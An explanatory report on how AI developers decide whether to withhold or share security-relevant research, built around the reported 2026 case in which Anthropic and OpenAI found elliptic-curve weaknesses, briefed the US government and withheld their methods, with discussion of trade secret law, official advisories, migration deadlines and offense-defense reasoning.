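# Withholding or sharing security-relevant AI research: what developers keep secret, what they give to defenders, and what each choice costs

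## What security-relevant AI research is and how a company can own it

Security-relevant AI research is work on artificial intelligence that shows how to find, exploit or prevent weaknesses in computer systems, ciphers or AI models. This knowledge used to come mostly from academic cryptographers, security firms and intelligence agencies. AI developers now produce it too, sometimes as a by-product of testing a new model. On December 5, 2026, the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said they had told the US government and would not publish their methods.

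A developer with a finding like that has to decide whom to tell and how much to say. This depends partly on the kind of knowledge, since a company can repair a bug in its own product but can't repair a broken cipher alone. It also depends on how much control the developer has over the knowledge, which is less than the word "own" suggests.

### Flaws in software and weaknesses in ciphers

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its maker did not intend. Programs take in data from strangers, such as web pages, pictures and login attempts. If a programmer forgot to check one kind of input, someone who sends that input may be able to read private files or take over the machine. An exploit is a working tool that takes advantage of a vulnerability in this way. The usual remedy is a patch, a corrected version of the program, which helps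 only the people who install it.

Makers have often tried to protect systems by hiding how they work. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the objection to this practice back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures the whole design. They concede that hiding how a well-built system works makes an attacker's job harder, but they object to relying on secrecy because fewer people then look for mistakes and the makers feel safer than they are. Modern encryption follows Kerckhoffs's principle, so anyone may read the algorithm and only the key, a large number, stays secret.

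Public-key encryption lets a shopper and a website communicate securely without having met to agree on a key. It relies on a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to undo. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but recovering them from the product could take a conventional computer billions of years, according to *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?*, an explainer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal encryption standards.

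Elliptic-curve cryptography, a widely used family of encryption and signature methods, relies on a different calculation. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 16x + 16. To "add" two points on it, draw the line through them, find where that line meets the curve a third time, and flip the third point over the horizontal axis. In *How Elliptic Curves Secure the Digital World*, Newton (2026) adds (1, 1) and (0, 4) to get (8, 20). A computer can add up 1,000 copies of a point P in 14 steps, nine doublings and five additions. Someone who sees only P and the result has to work out the multiplier, 1,000. Real systems do the same arithmetic with whole numbers that wrap around at a huge prime, and the secret multiplier can have nearly 80 digits. When Newton wrote in October 2026, no efficient way to recover it on well-chosen curves was publicly known.

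Two strangers, Alice and Bob, can use this to create a shared key. Alice picks a secret number *a* and sends Bob *a*P. Bob picks a secret number *b* and sends back *b*P. Each multiplies what they received by their own secret number, so both get *ab*P, while an eavesdropper who saw only P, *a*P and *b*P does not. They then switch to faster encryption that uses the shared key. Nobody has proved that the backward calculation is hard. People believe it is because many capable people have looked for a shortcut and none has reported finding one, so a single mathematical discovery could undo much of the security that depends on it.

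Post-quantum cryptography replaces these calculations with others because large enough quantum computers, if engineers manage to build them, could solve both the factoring and the elliptic-curve problem. Of the first four replacement algorithms that NIST selected, three are based on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, and one on hash functions, which reduce any file to a short fingerprint. NIST finalized three standards in 2024. Andrew Regenscheid, a mathematician at the agency, writes in NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk* that cryptographers around the world spent seven years attacking the candidates in public and found weaknesses in some of them. He considers the discovery of those weaknesses part of the reason to trust the algorithms that survived.

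### Five things a developer may hold

The simplest kind of security-relevant finding is a particular software flaw, such as a bug in a video player that lets a doctored file take over the phone that opens it. Once the software's maker knows about the flaw, its programmers can nearly always fix the faulty code. Knowledge of the flaw then loses its value to attackers about as fast as users update.

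A general method of attack, such as a mathematical shortcut for breaking a cipher, works against many products at once. Products that use a broken cipher can be fixed only if someone has already built an alternative, and even then the switch is slow. NIST puts the time from standardizing an algorithm to its full use at 10 to 20 years. New encryption also can't protect messages that an adversary has already copied and stored in the hope of reading them later. NIST describes this "harvest now, decrypt later" problem in the context of quantum computers, but it applies to any break in a cipher.

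The third thing is a model that can find flaws or attacks, such as the unreleased models that the two companies were testing. Patching one flaw doesn't stop the model from finding others. The developer can instead limit who uses the model, train it to refuse certain requests, and guard its weights, the numbers that make it up. Defenders (anyone responsible for protecting a system, from its maker to a public agency) can also use such a model to look for flaws in their own systems before an attacker does.

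A method for making models safe is itself a fix. It might be a training procedure that stops a model from helping to design attacks on encryption, or a filter that catches requests for such help. Any developer who learns the method can apply it, but a detailed description of a filter may also show attackers what it misses.

Last, a developer may hold evidence of what a model can do, such as a test result showing that it found serious flaws in a widely used program. The evidence itself contains nothing to repair, but it can serve as a warning. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. Evidence also shows rivals what is within reach. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 literature review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, cites the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-3,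 which likely sped up the spread of similar models, partly through publicity.

One discovery often contains several of these. The December 2026 announcement concerned a weakness in a cipher, the models involved in finding it, and new safeguards on those models. A developer can treat these parts separately, which makes many compromises between sharing and withholding possible. For example, it can publish evidence that a weakness exists but withhold the method.

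### What a trade secret protects

Owning security-relevant AI research mostly means having a legal claim against people who take it wrongfully. The main protection is trade secret law, which covers information that has commercial value because it is secret. It protects against theft but not against independent discovery.

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets trade secret owners sue in federal court. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret, including methods, formulas and code, if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943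 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets a similar test. The information must not be generally known among people who normally deal with such information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Under either test, a technique that every security specialist knows is not a trade secret, even if the general public has never heard of it.

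An owner's measures to protect a secret can be reasonable without being perfect. Under the commentary to the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, prosecutors must show that the owner guarded the secret, but they need not "prove a negative" by showing that nobody ever disclosed it. Relevant measures include restricting access to a finding and tightening security around the models, as Anthropic and OpenAI report having done.

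Knowledge of how to attack other people's software can qualify as a trade secret. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* describes how Peter Williams, a manager at the contractor, stole at least eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. The contractor had meant to sell them only to the US government and select allies. Prosecutors charged Williams with stealing his employer's trade secrets, and the judge ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, according to the department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. As this case shows, trade secret law treats an exploit as an asset of whoever developed it. The law doesn't give the maker of the flawed product a right to be told about the flaw.

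It is less clear whether a finding qualifies as a trade secret if a company withholds it only to protect the public and never means to sell it. Its secrecy is valuable, but not obviously in a commercial way. A court might well still accept the claim, because both definitions include potential value and a recital of the EU directive also covers harm to the holder's "scientific and technical potential" or strategic position. An outsider could hardly judge this in advance. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar problem with software, where nobody can tell whether code qualifies as a trade secret without examining it, but disclosing the code may destroy its status, so most companies just assert that it qualifies.

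The law allows or requires some disclosures of trade secrets. Under the EU directive, courts must dismiss a claim against someone who revealed a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest, and companies must give secrets to authorities where other laws require it. US law gives immunity to people who report a suspected crime in confidence to an official or a lawyer.

### Why others may find the same thing

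The American definition of "improper means" covers theft, bribery, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. It expressly excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it). The European Union likewise lists independent discovery as lawful, along with taking apart or testing a product that is on the market. The stated purpose is to keep innovation and competition going. There is also a practical reason, which is that trade secrets appear in no register, so a researcher required to avoid other people's secrets could not know what to avoid.

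Two companies can lawfully hold the same secret, and neither can stop the other from doing so. According to the official comment on a model American statute, quoted in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), even someone who extracts a secret by long and expensive reverse engineering can have a trade secret in the result.

Contracts narrow this freedom a little, but only for those who agree to them. The legal scholar Camilla Hrdy has pointed out that ChatGPT's terms of use bar customers from many kinds of reverse engineering. The EU directive allows such terms within limits set by other law. Distillation, which trains one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, raises the same issue.

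The protection secrecy gives varies widely across the five kinds of knowledge. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* points out that a company's control over data can hinder both reverse engineering and independent invention. This applies fairly well to a large AI model but not to a weakness in a public cipher, because the cipher's equations are published and a rival needs only skill and computing power to find the weakness. Independent rediscovery, in which another party finds the same weakness without being told of it, is then a matter of time, though no outsider can say how long it will take.

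### Patents and mathematical facts

A patent would stop independent inventors as well as thieves from using an idea, but the applicant must describe the invention well enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it. Patent offices normally publish that description 18 months after filing. The exclusive rights last about 20 years, after which anyone may use the idea, whereas a trade secret has no expiry date.

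Patenting a method of attack makes no sense, because the patent would publish the method, and criminals and intelligence services could use it without seeking a license. Patenting a safety method is at least conceivable, since publication would spread the idea, but other developers would need permission to use it.

Nobody can patent a mathematical fact as such. American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas or laws of nature. In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), the Supreme Court refused a patent on a procedure for converting numbers from one binary form to another because it would in effect have covered the formula itself. The European Patent Convention similarly excludes mathematical methods. However, an inventor can sometimes patent a practical procedure built on the mathematics. Claus Schnorr held a US patent on a digital signature scheme until 2010, but the patent did not cover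 the difficulty of the underlying mathematical problem.

Anthropic and OpenAI note that the weaknesses they found are in the underlying mathematics "and have always existed". The companies cannot own these weaknesses, but they can keep them secret, as anyone can with an unpublished theorem, and they can take action against an employee who takes the notes without permission.

### Who wants the knowledge, and what a developer can do with it

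Competitors want methods that would save them research time, and trade secret law restrains them best because they have offices, assets and reputations. Criminals want anything that works against unpatched systems. Hostile states want the same, and can also store encrypted traffic for years in the hope of decrypting it later. Lawsuits do little to deter either group. Defenders need enough detail to act, which for a software flaw may be a few lines of code and for a cipher may be only the advice to replace it. Governments are harder to classify, since the same state may protect its citizens' computers and break into other countries'.

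A developer has many options between silence and full publication. Wasil and colleagues distinguish them by what the developer shares, with whom and when.

| Option | Who learns what |
|---|---|
| Silence | Nobody outside the developer learns anything |
| Report to a government | Officials learn of the weakness and perhaps the method |
| Coordinated disclosure | The maker of the flawed product learns first; the public learns after a fix or a deadline |
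| Sharing among developers | Competitors receive a safety method or test result on agreed terms |
| Restricted access | Vetted users work with a capability that the public cannot use |
| Warning without the method | Everyone learns that a weakness exists and what to do, but not how to find or exploit it |
| Staged release | The public gets a weaker version of a model first and stronger ones later |
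| Full publication | Everyone gets all the details at once |

A developer can combine these options or move from one to another, but only toward more openness. Wasil and colleagues stress that a developer can reverse a decision to withhold information but cannot take the information back once it is released. Withholding is only partly reversible, though, because someone else may find the weakness in the meantime, and defenders cannot recover the months they could have spent preparing.

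Hall and colleagues report that security researchers broadly favor disclosing weaknesses in stages and eventually publishing them, but disagree about the timetable. Researchers developed this norm largely around software flaws, which makers can often patch soon after the first report. When a cipher may take ten years or more to replace, the norm doesn't settle how long the method of attacking it should stay private.

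## The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found and withheld in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI warned the public about the weaknesses but withheld the method. The warning came out in pieces during the first week of December 2026, and the US government spoke before the companies did. Anyone who wanted to know more had to rely on guesswork and newspaper reports, several of which were based on unnamed sources.

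### The discoveries and the private reports

Anthropic and OpenAI say only that they made the discoveries "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. It isn't clear how much of the work the models did. The companies credit their researchers, whereas a wire story, ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), credits the models. According to Tangermann's summary of a December 7 New York Times report, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (2026), researchers instructed AI models to probe cryptography in current use, which turned up a weakness that nobody had publicly described.

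The Times's sources, whom Tangermann does not name, said that Anthropic had known about the weakness since at least October and that OpenAI replicated it in November. Both companies say they reported their findings "promptly" to the US government and then consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when. They have not given the dates of those reports. If the October date is right, at least a month passed between the first discovery and the first public warning, on December 2.

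A Reuters report of December 6 gives some indirect support for the October date. In it, an unnamed source said that Anthropic's cryptography research had been in a "holding pattern" since October, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026). A company that had just found something serious would have a reason to stop and consult.

A few outsiders learned of the discovery privately. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American government systems, briefed its British counterpart in defensive work, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, also received a briefing. Most organizations that would have to replace their encryption did not learn of it until December.

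### Two official notices on December 2

On December 2, the NSA published a notice telling the owners, operators and vendors of National Security Systems, which hold the government's classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use, and that these, alongside existing concerns about quantum computers, presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

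The same day, the NSA issued a second statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The three agencies also reported that American companies had disclosed discoveries about cryptography in current use. They linked these discoveries to the newest AI models' ability to solve mathematical problems that no one had solved before. But they judged, in consultation with the companies, that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

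Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two descriptions, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They can both be true, because the NSA was describing the new discoveries and quantum computers together, to readers whose secrets may need to last for decades, while the three agencies ruled out only a threat that was both immediate and widespread. An expensive attack that a few governments might be able to carry out in several years would fit both notices. Still, a bank or hospital reading both could not have worked out whether it had weeks or years, because neither notice named an algorithm or gave the cost of an attack.

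Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that it does not approve for government use, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. For systems that can't yet switch to post-quantum methods, it suggested larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. The agency did not say that anyone had broken the methods on its removal list.

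Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, lists the preparations the NSA wanted: inventorying public-key algorithms, deciding what to do about equipment that can't be patched, and moving to the current version of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. From January 1, 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. That rule predates the NSA's warning, so operators who had planned for it had already started this work.

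Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University who has worked on cryptography, called this kind of warning from the NSA "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

The timing also caused confusion. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards the NSA was now telling people to adopt. Matishak and Martin wrote that it was unclear whether the agencies meant that research. They saw signs that the agencies meant something else, since the NSA referred to "companies" in the plural and had not changed its recommendation of the lattice-based standards. The companies confirmed three days later that the two matters were unrelated.

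### Support from industry and confirmation from Britain

A few hours after the government's notices, eight technology companies backed the advice in a joint statement. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. They urged organizations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards "as soon as possible". Anthropic and OpenAI had made the discoveries behind the warning but did not publicly confirm this until December 5. The statement showed that companies running much of the internet took the advice seriously, but readers could not tell which signatories had seen the evidence and which were trusting the government.

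Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, was more forthcoming, writing on X that the company had received a briefing, that the matter was "a big deal", and that people should assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. According to TechSpot, Prince added that the researchers had given the industry time to act before any techniques became public.

NIST responded late on December 3 with a short statement, which the privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) describes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The agency said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, told organizations to speed up their transition and promised an earlier schedule for retiring the old methods. It did not name any affected algorithm. Soghoian points out that NIST expressed this confidence after assessing "the research Anthropic reported", which apparently meant the published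 lattice work and not the secret findings. Defenders who usually look to NIST for advice on civilian encryption therefore learned little about the problem that had prompted the warning.

Also on December 3, the Financial Times identified Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies behind the discoveries. It quoted Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technical officer, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NCSC told the newspaper the finding concerned algorithms other than the lattice-based ones, and that Whitehouse saw no immediate threat.

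Whitehouse's statement is the best public evidence that the weakness is real, because Whitehouse spoke on the record and works for neither the companies nor the US government. But it falls short of an independent check, because the NCSC learned of the discovery from the NSA and Constantin doesn't say whether British mathematicians reproduced the result. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, urged organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster but asked most users for "a measured approach", according to Otto.

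### The companies' statement of December 5

On Saturday, December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government had been referring to their discoveries. They said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They would keep their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, read the statement as a strong sign that no collapse of encryption was imminent. The companies' plans still suggest that they consider the problem serious. They are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027 instead of "several years out", with critical systems finishing earlier. That leaves less than seven months for work that organizations usually spread over years. A company has little reason to accept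 that expense if it thinks the danger is remote. But Anthropic and OpenAI are unusually attractive targets for foreign intelligence services, so their schedule may not be right for a small business.

The companies consulted the government about what to disclose, so outsiders can't tell whether they themselves wanted to keep the algorithm's name secret or agreed to do so at officials' request. This makes it hard to judge the decision as the companies' own. It also limits what outsiders can infer from the secrecy about how severe the weakness is, since an intelligence agency may have reasons for secrecy that a company lacks.

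### What the companies disclosed and what they withheld

The New York Times reported on December 7 that, according to its sources, the weakness concerns a "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography. An attacker would not need a quantum computer to exploit it, as Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) also notes. The companies' statement contains neither detail.

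| Question | What the companies and US agencies disclosed by December 5 | What press reports added by December 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a weakness exist? | Yes, in the mathematics behind some cryptography in current use | The NCSC called the discovery valid |
| Which algorithm does it affect? | Withheld | A weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography |
| Which standards are unaffected? | NIST's post-quantum standards | Nothing further |
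| How does the attack work? | Withheld | It does not need a quantum computer |
| When did the companies find it? | "In recent months"; exact dates withheld | Anthropic by October, OpenAI in November |
| What would an attack cost? | Withheld, apart from the assurance that there is no immediate threat | Nothing further |
| What should defenders do? | Move to post-quantum cryptography | Nothing further |

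The amount of computation an attack needs is probably the withheld item that matters most to defenders. The best publicly known attack on a well-chosen elliptic curve takes a number of steps roughly equal to the square root of the number of points on the curve. A curve of the common 256-bit size has about 2²⁵⁶ points, so the attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine that performed a billion billion steps per second would need more than ten trillion years to finish.

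If a new method cut the work to 2¹⁰⁰ steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken because it would no longer give the protection it was designed to give, but the same machine would still need about 40,000 years to complete the attack. At 2⁸⁰ steps, it would finish in two weeks. These figures are only illustrations. The assurance of "no immediate threat" suggests that an attack is still impractical, but nothing public shows how far the real discovery reduces the work.

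Without that number, a defender can't calculate whether replacing a system this year is worth the money. Protecting a payment that will be over in a minute requires knowing only that nobody can carry out the attack today, but an adversary may already have copied medical records, so a defender protecting those needs to know whether anyone could carry it out in 20 years.

### How outsiders filled the gaps

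Specialists began to work out the missing details within a day. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, compared the methods that the NSA wanted removed with those it would tolerate temporarily. He concluded, as quoted by Tsai, that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". RSA and P-384, a larger curve, might serve as a stopgap. Valsorda reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without great progress in building quantum computers, which the NSA had not mentioned.

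The first part of this argument has a weak point. As Matishak and Martin note, the NSA doesn't approve any of the methods on its removal list for use in national security systems. It would have had reason to tell operators to remove them even if nobody had discovered anything new. The second part is stronger, and the Times's sources later supported it.

According to Soghoian, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable but unnamed source that someone had broken P-256, a NIST-approved 256-bit curve that much of the internet uses. Schneier cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" in a different sense from most people. P-256 could be the "weaker version" in the Times report, since a 256-bit curve is weaker than a 384-bit one, but other curves would fit too. Neither the companies nor the government had confirmed any of them by December 8.

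The official silence about the algorithm therefore gave limited protection. It is hard to tell defenders what to replace first without also showing attackers where to look. But none of these guesses came with an explanation of how the attack works, so on the public evidence the companies had kept the more dangerous part secret.

Silence also left room for exaggeration. Futurism, the outlet that published Tangermann, had earlier run the headline "NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols", although the agency had not said this. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. According to Soghoian, former NSA official Rob Joyce also said that people were reading too much into the notices,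 which described a strategic priority and not an emergency.

This pointed to a noticeably slower response than Prince's advice to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were both affected. Prince had received a briefing but could not share the details, and the public could not tell how much Joyce knew, so a nonspecialist had little basis for choosing between them.

### Bitcoin

Bitcoin was an obvious worry because its owners authorize payments with elliptic-curve signatures. Anyone who could calculate an owner's private key from the matching public key could spend the owner's coins. Futurism reported that bitcoin's price had "Collapsed Spectacularly" as fear spread that AI was cracking its cryptography. The timing of the fall that week does not alone show how much of the selling came from this fear.

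On December 5, around the time of the companies' statement, bitcoin rose about 3%, from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief. The companies had not said whether their findings affected bitcoin's mathematics, so traders who bought or sold on the news were guessing.

Some owners took precautions. Tsai quotes a report by Omkar Godbole of the news site CoinDesk that four wallets, inactive since bitcoin's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins to newer and more secure address formats on December 3. Each transfer was worth about $2.2 million at December 5 prices. Many of the earliest bitcoin addresses display the owner's public key, which an attacker would need to start the calculation. Several newer formats show only a hash of the key until the owner spends the coins. Moving old coins is therefore a sensible defense against a weakness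 in elliptic curves, and an owner can do it without knowing how the attack works.

Nobody had publicly shown that an attacker used the weakness. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) points out that the reported finding does not show that bitcoin, bank transactions or communications systems were breached.

### New deadlines for browsers and certificates

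In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), posted on December 3, Google's Chrome security team responded by announcing that from March 15, 2027, Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. A certificate authority is an organization that signs certificates stating which public key belongs to which website. The browser checks the signature on a site's certificate before it treats the connection as secure. Usually it follows a chain from the site's certificate through an intermediate one to a root certificate that it already trusts.

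Chrome will check the authorities' keys in this chain but not, for now, the website's own key. This order makes sense if the aim is to limit the worst damage first, because an attacker who recovered an authority's secret key could forge certificates for almost any site, whereas one website's key would let them impersonate only that site.

Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, calculated that about one in four unexpired certificates depends on an authority with a P-256 key. Nearly all of these certificates will expire before the deadline anyway, so most site owners will get a suitable one at their next renewal. The authorities have the harder job, because they must issue the replacements from chains that use RSA or P-384 all the way up to the root. Visitors to a site that misses the deadline will see a full-page warning.

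Some certificate authorities had less to change. Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026) notes that Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit authority, already uses 384-bit keys in its elliptic-curve roots and intermediates. Google's authority now steers customers away from one of its elliptic-curve roots and toward RSA.

Replacing the authorities' keys protects against forged certificates but doesn't keep recorded traffic secret. To keep it secret, Google wants websites to turn on a hybrid key exchange, which combines an elliptic-curve method with a post-quantum one. An eavesdropper would have to break both to read the traffic. This also gives some protection against mistakes in the newer mathematics, which researchers have had less time to test.

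Other organizations also moved their dates. The newsletter *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarizes several of the changes.

| Organization | Planned change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Require quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases for national security systems | January 1, 2027 (set before the warning) |
| Let's Encrypt | Offer quantum-resistant certificates | Early February 2027 |
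| Google Chrome | Stop trusting authorities that use P-256 keys | March 15, 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography | First half of 2027, previously several years away |
| Cloudflare | Complete its move to post-quantum cryptography | 2027, previously 2029 |

The deadlines for US federal agencies are less clear because news reports differ about the executive order President Trump signed in June 2026. Otto writes that it moved the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin write that agencies still have until 2035 to finish but must protect their most important systems sooner, with key exchange due by 2030 and digital signatures by 2031. The second account is more detailed and would explain Otto's 2030 date. Under either account, the companies that know most about the weakness plan to finish years before the government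 must.

The new dates are the strongest evidence that a warning can prompt action even when the attack method is withheld. Within days, Google and Cloudflare committed to specific changes, and neither had to publish an attack to justify them. But both have large security teams, and Cloudflare had received a private briefing. Soghoian worries about other organizations. A hurried migration costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline. An organization that doesn't know which of its systems are most exposed may also start with the wrong ones.

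### Whether OpenAI made the discovery independently

The companies say that their researchers found the weaknesses "separately". According to Tangermann, the Times's sources said that OpenAI managed to "replicate" a result that Anthropic already had, and EconoTimes writes that OpenAI "largely reproduced" it. Scientists normally speak of replicating a result when they know about it beforehand. If OpenAI knew about Anthropic's result, "separately" is misleading.

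The two accounts may still be compatible. OpenAI could have reached the same result without any hint, and the newspaper's sources could have called this replication simply because OpenAI came second. Or OpenAI might have heard that a weakness existed, perhaps even in which family of curves, and then worked out the method alone. The companies may also have found several weaknesses between them, only some of which overlap. They refer to "weaknesses" in the plural, and the word "largely" suggests that the two results are not identical. The companies could settle the matter by publishing their discovery dates and what each knew about the other's work, but they have chosen to withhold the dates.

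The answer affects how long secrecy can be expected to last. If OpenAI had no hint, it made the discovery independently and soon after Anthropic. The reported months allow a gap of anything from a day to about two months, or longer if Anthropic made its discovery before October. Other developers with comparable models might then soon find the same thing, whatever Anthropic and OpenAI publish. But this is only one case, involving two American companies with some of the strongest models in the world, so it would be weak evidence of how soon a weaker laboratory could do the same.

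If OpenAI knew there was something to find, the case is better evidence of the risk created by the warning itself than of how likely unaided rediscovery is. A mathematician who knows a shortcut exists can keep going after failures that would persuade others to give up. Since December 2, every capable laboratory has known that AI companies found a weakness in cryptography in current use, and since December 7 the press has pointed them to elliptic curves. These laboratories may now be in much the same position as OpenAI was when it set out to reproduce Anthropic's result.

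## Estimating whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more

A developer deciding whether to publish an attack method has to judge whether defenders would get more use from the details than attackers would, and whether, if the method stays secret, defenders will replace whatever it breaks before an attacker works it out. Researchers have listed the factors that decide who gains and have measured a few of them, so a developer can make at least a rough estimate. People often rely instead on a rule of thumb from software security, such as that attackers probably know already.

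### What each side gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing a finding increases or reduces deliberate harm overall. They leave out accidental harm and the other benefits of publication, such as faster science, so a developer might accept some loss of security if those other benefits are large.

To estimate how much disclosure helps attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe start with what attackers would have known anyway, which they call counterfactual possession. An attacker who would have discovered the method or bought it from another attacker gains little from reading it in a journal. Researchers often add that another scientist will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe tell them to ignore this, because if everyone reasoned that way, everyone would publish. Instead, they want researchers to ask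 which decision the whole field should make. This rule is sensible for a profession but awkward for a single company, because if a rival is about to publish, defenders have only weeks to prepare and the company should warn them sooner.

Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some publications contain everything an attack needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and years of training. Publication therefore gives the most help to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a method but not to discover it. The size of this zone depends on what the developer releases. Working attack code helps almost anyone, whereas a mathematical insight that only a handful of people could have had helps anyone else who can follow the argument. For a new way to break a cipher, the zone probably includes smaller intelligence services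 and a few well-funded criminal groups. Defensive knowledge can help attackers too, since a description of a detector may show them how to avoid it.

Disclosure can give defenders an idea for a fix or just a warning. A warning is valuable when a system has many possible weaknesses and nobody knows which are real, but it adds little when the danger is obvious. The benefit also depends on how many people will work on a defense, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to deploy. A website's owner can protect every visitor by changing the code once, but locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have required a visit to every building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but publishing such findings was normal in computer security, the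 researcher's field.

### Software flaws, AI research and slow patching

Shevlane and Dafoe think disclosing software flaws usually helps defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, because finding a bug is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

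Shevlane and Dafoe were writing after OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from software security. One of two students who replicated the model pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that AI misuse is harder to patch. When criminals cloned a chief executive's voice to commit fraud over the phone, they exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no update can remove. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

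AI research now finds software flaws and attacks on ciphers as well as producing fake voices, so it no longer makes sense to treat it as one category. Shevlane and Dafoe's reasons are still useful if a developer applies them to each kind of knowledge separately.

For a particular software flaw, their argument depends on people installing the patch, and many organizations are slow to do so. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. In 2017, the WannaCry malware locked files on hundreds of thousands of computers two months after Microsoft released a patch that would have stopped it. The same year, attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. The company had received a government alert and patched most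 of its systems within days, but it missed one old web application, which the attackers used to get in two months later.

These cases are memorable because they went badly, so they can't show how typical such delays are. But an official advisory quoted by Schneier (2024), in *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*, found that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after its disclosure. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make the problem worse by turning published descriptions into working attacks faster, and by making it worthwhile to attack organizations that criminals used to ignore. The software's maker still needs to be told about a flaw in order to fix it, but these risks are a reason to be careful about how much detail the public gets while many users remain unpatched.

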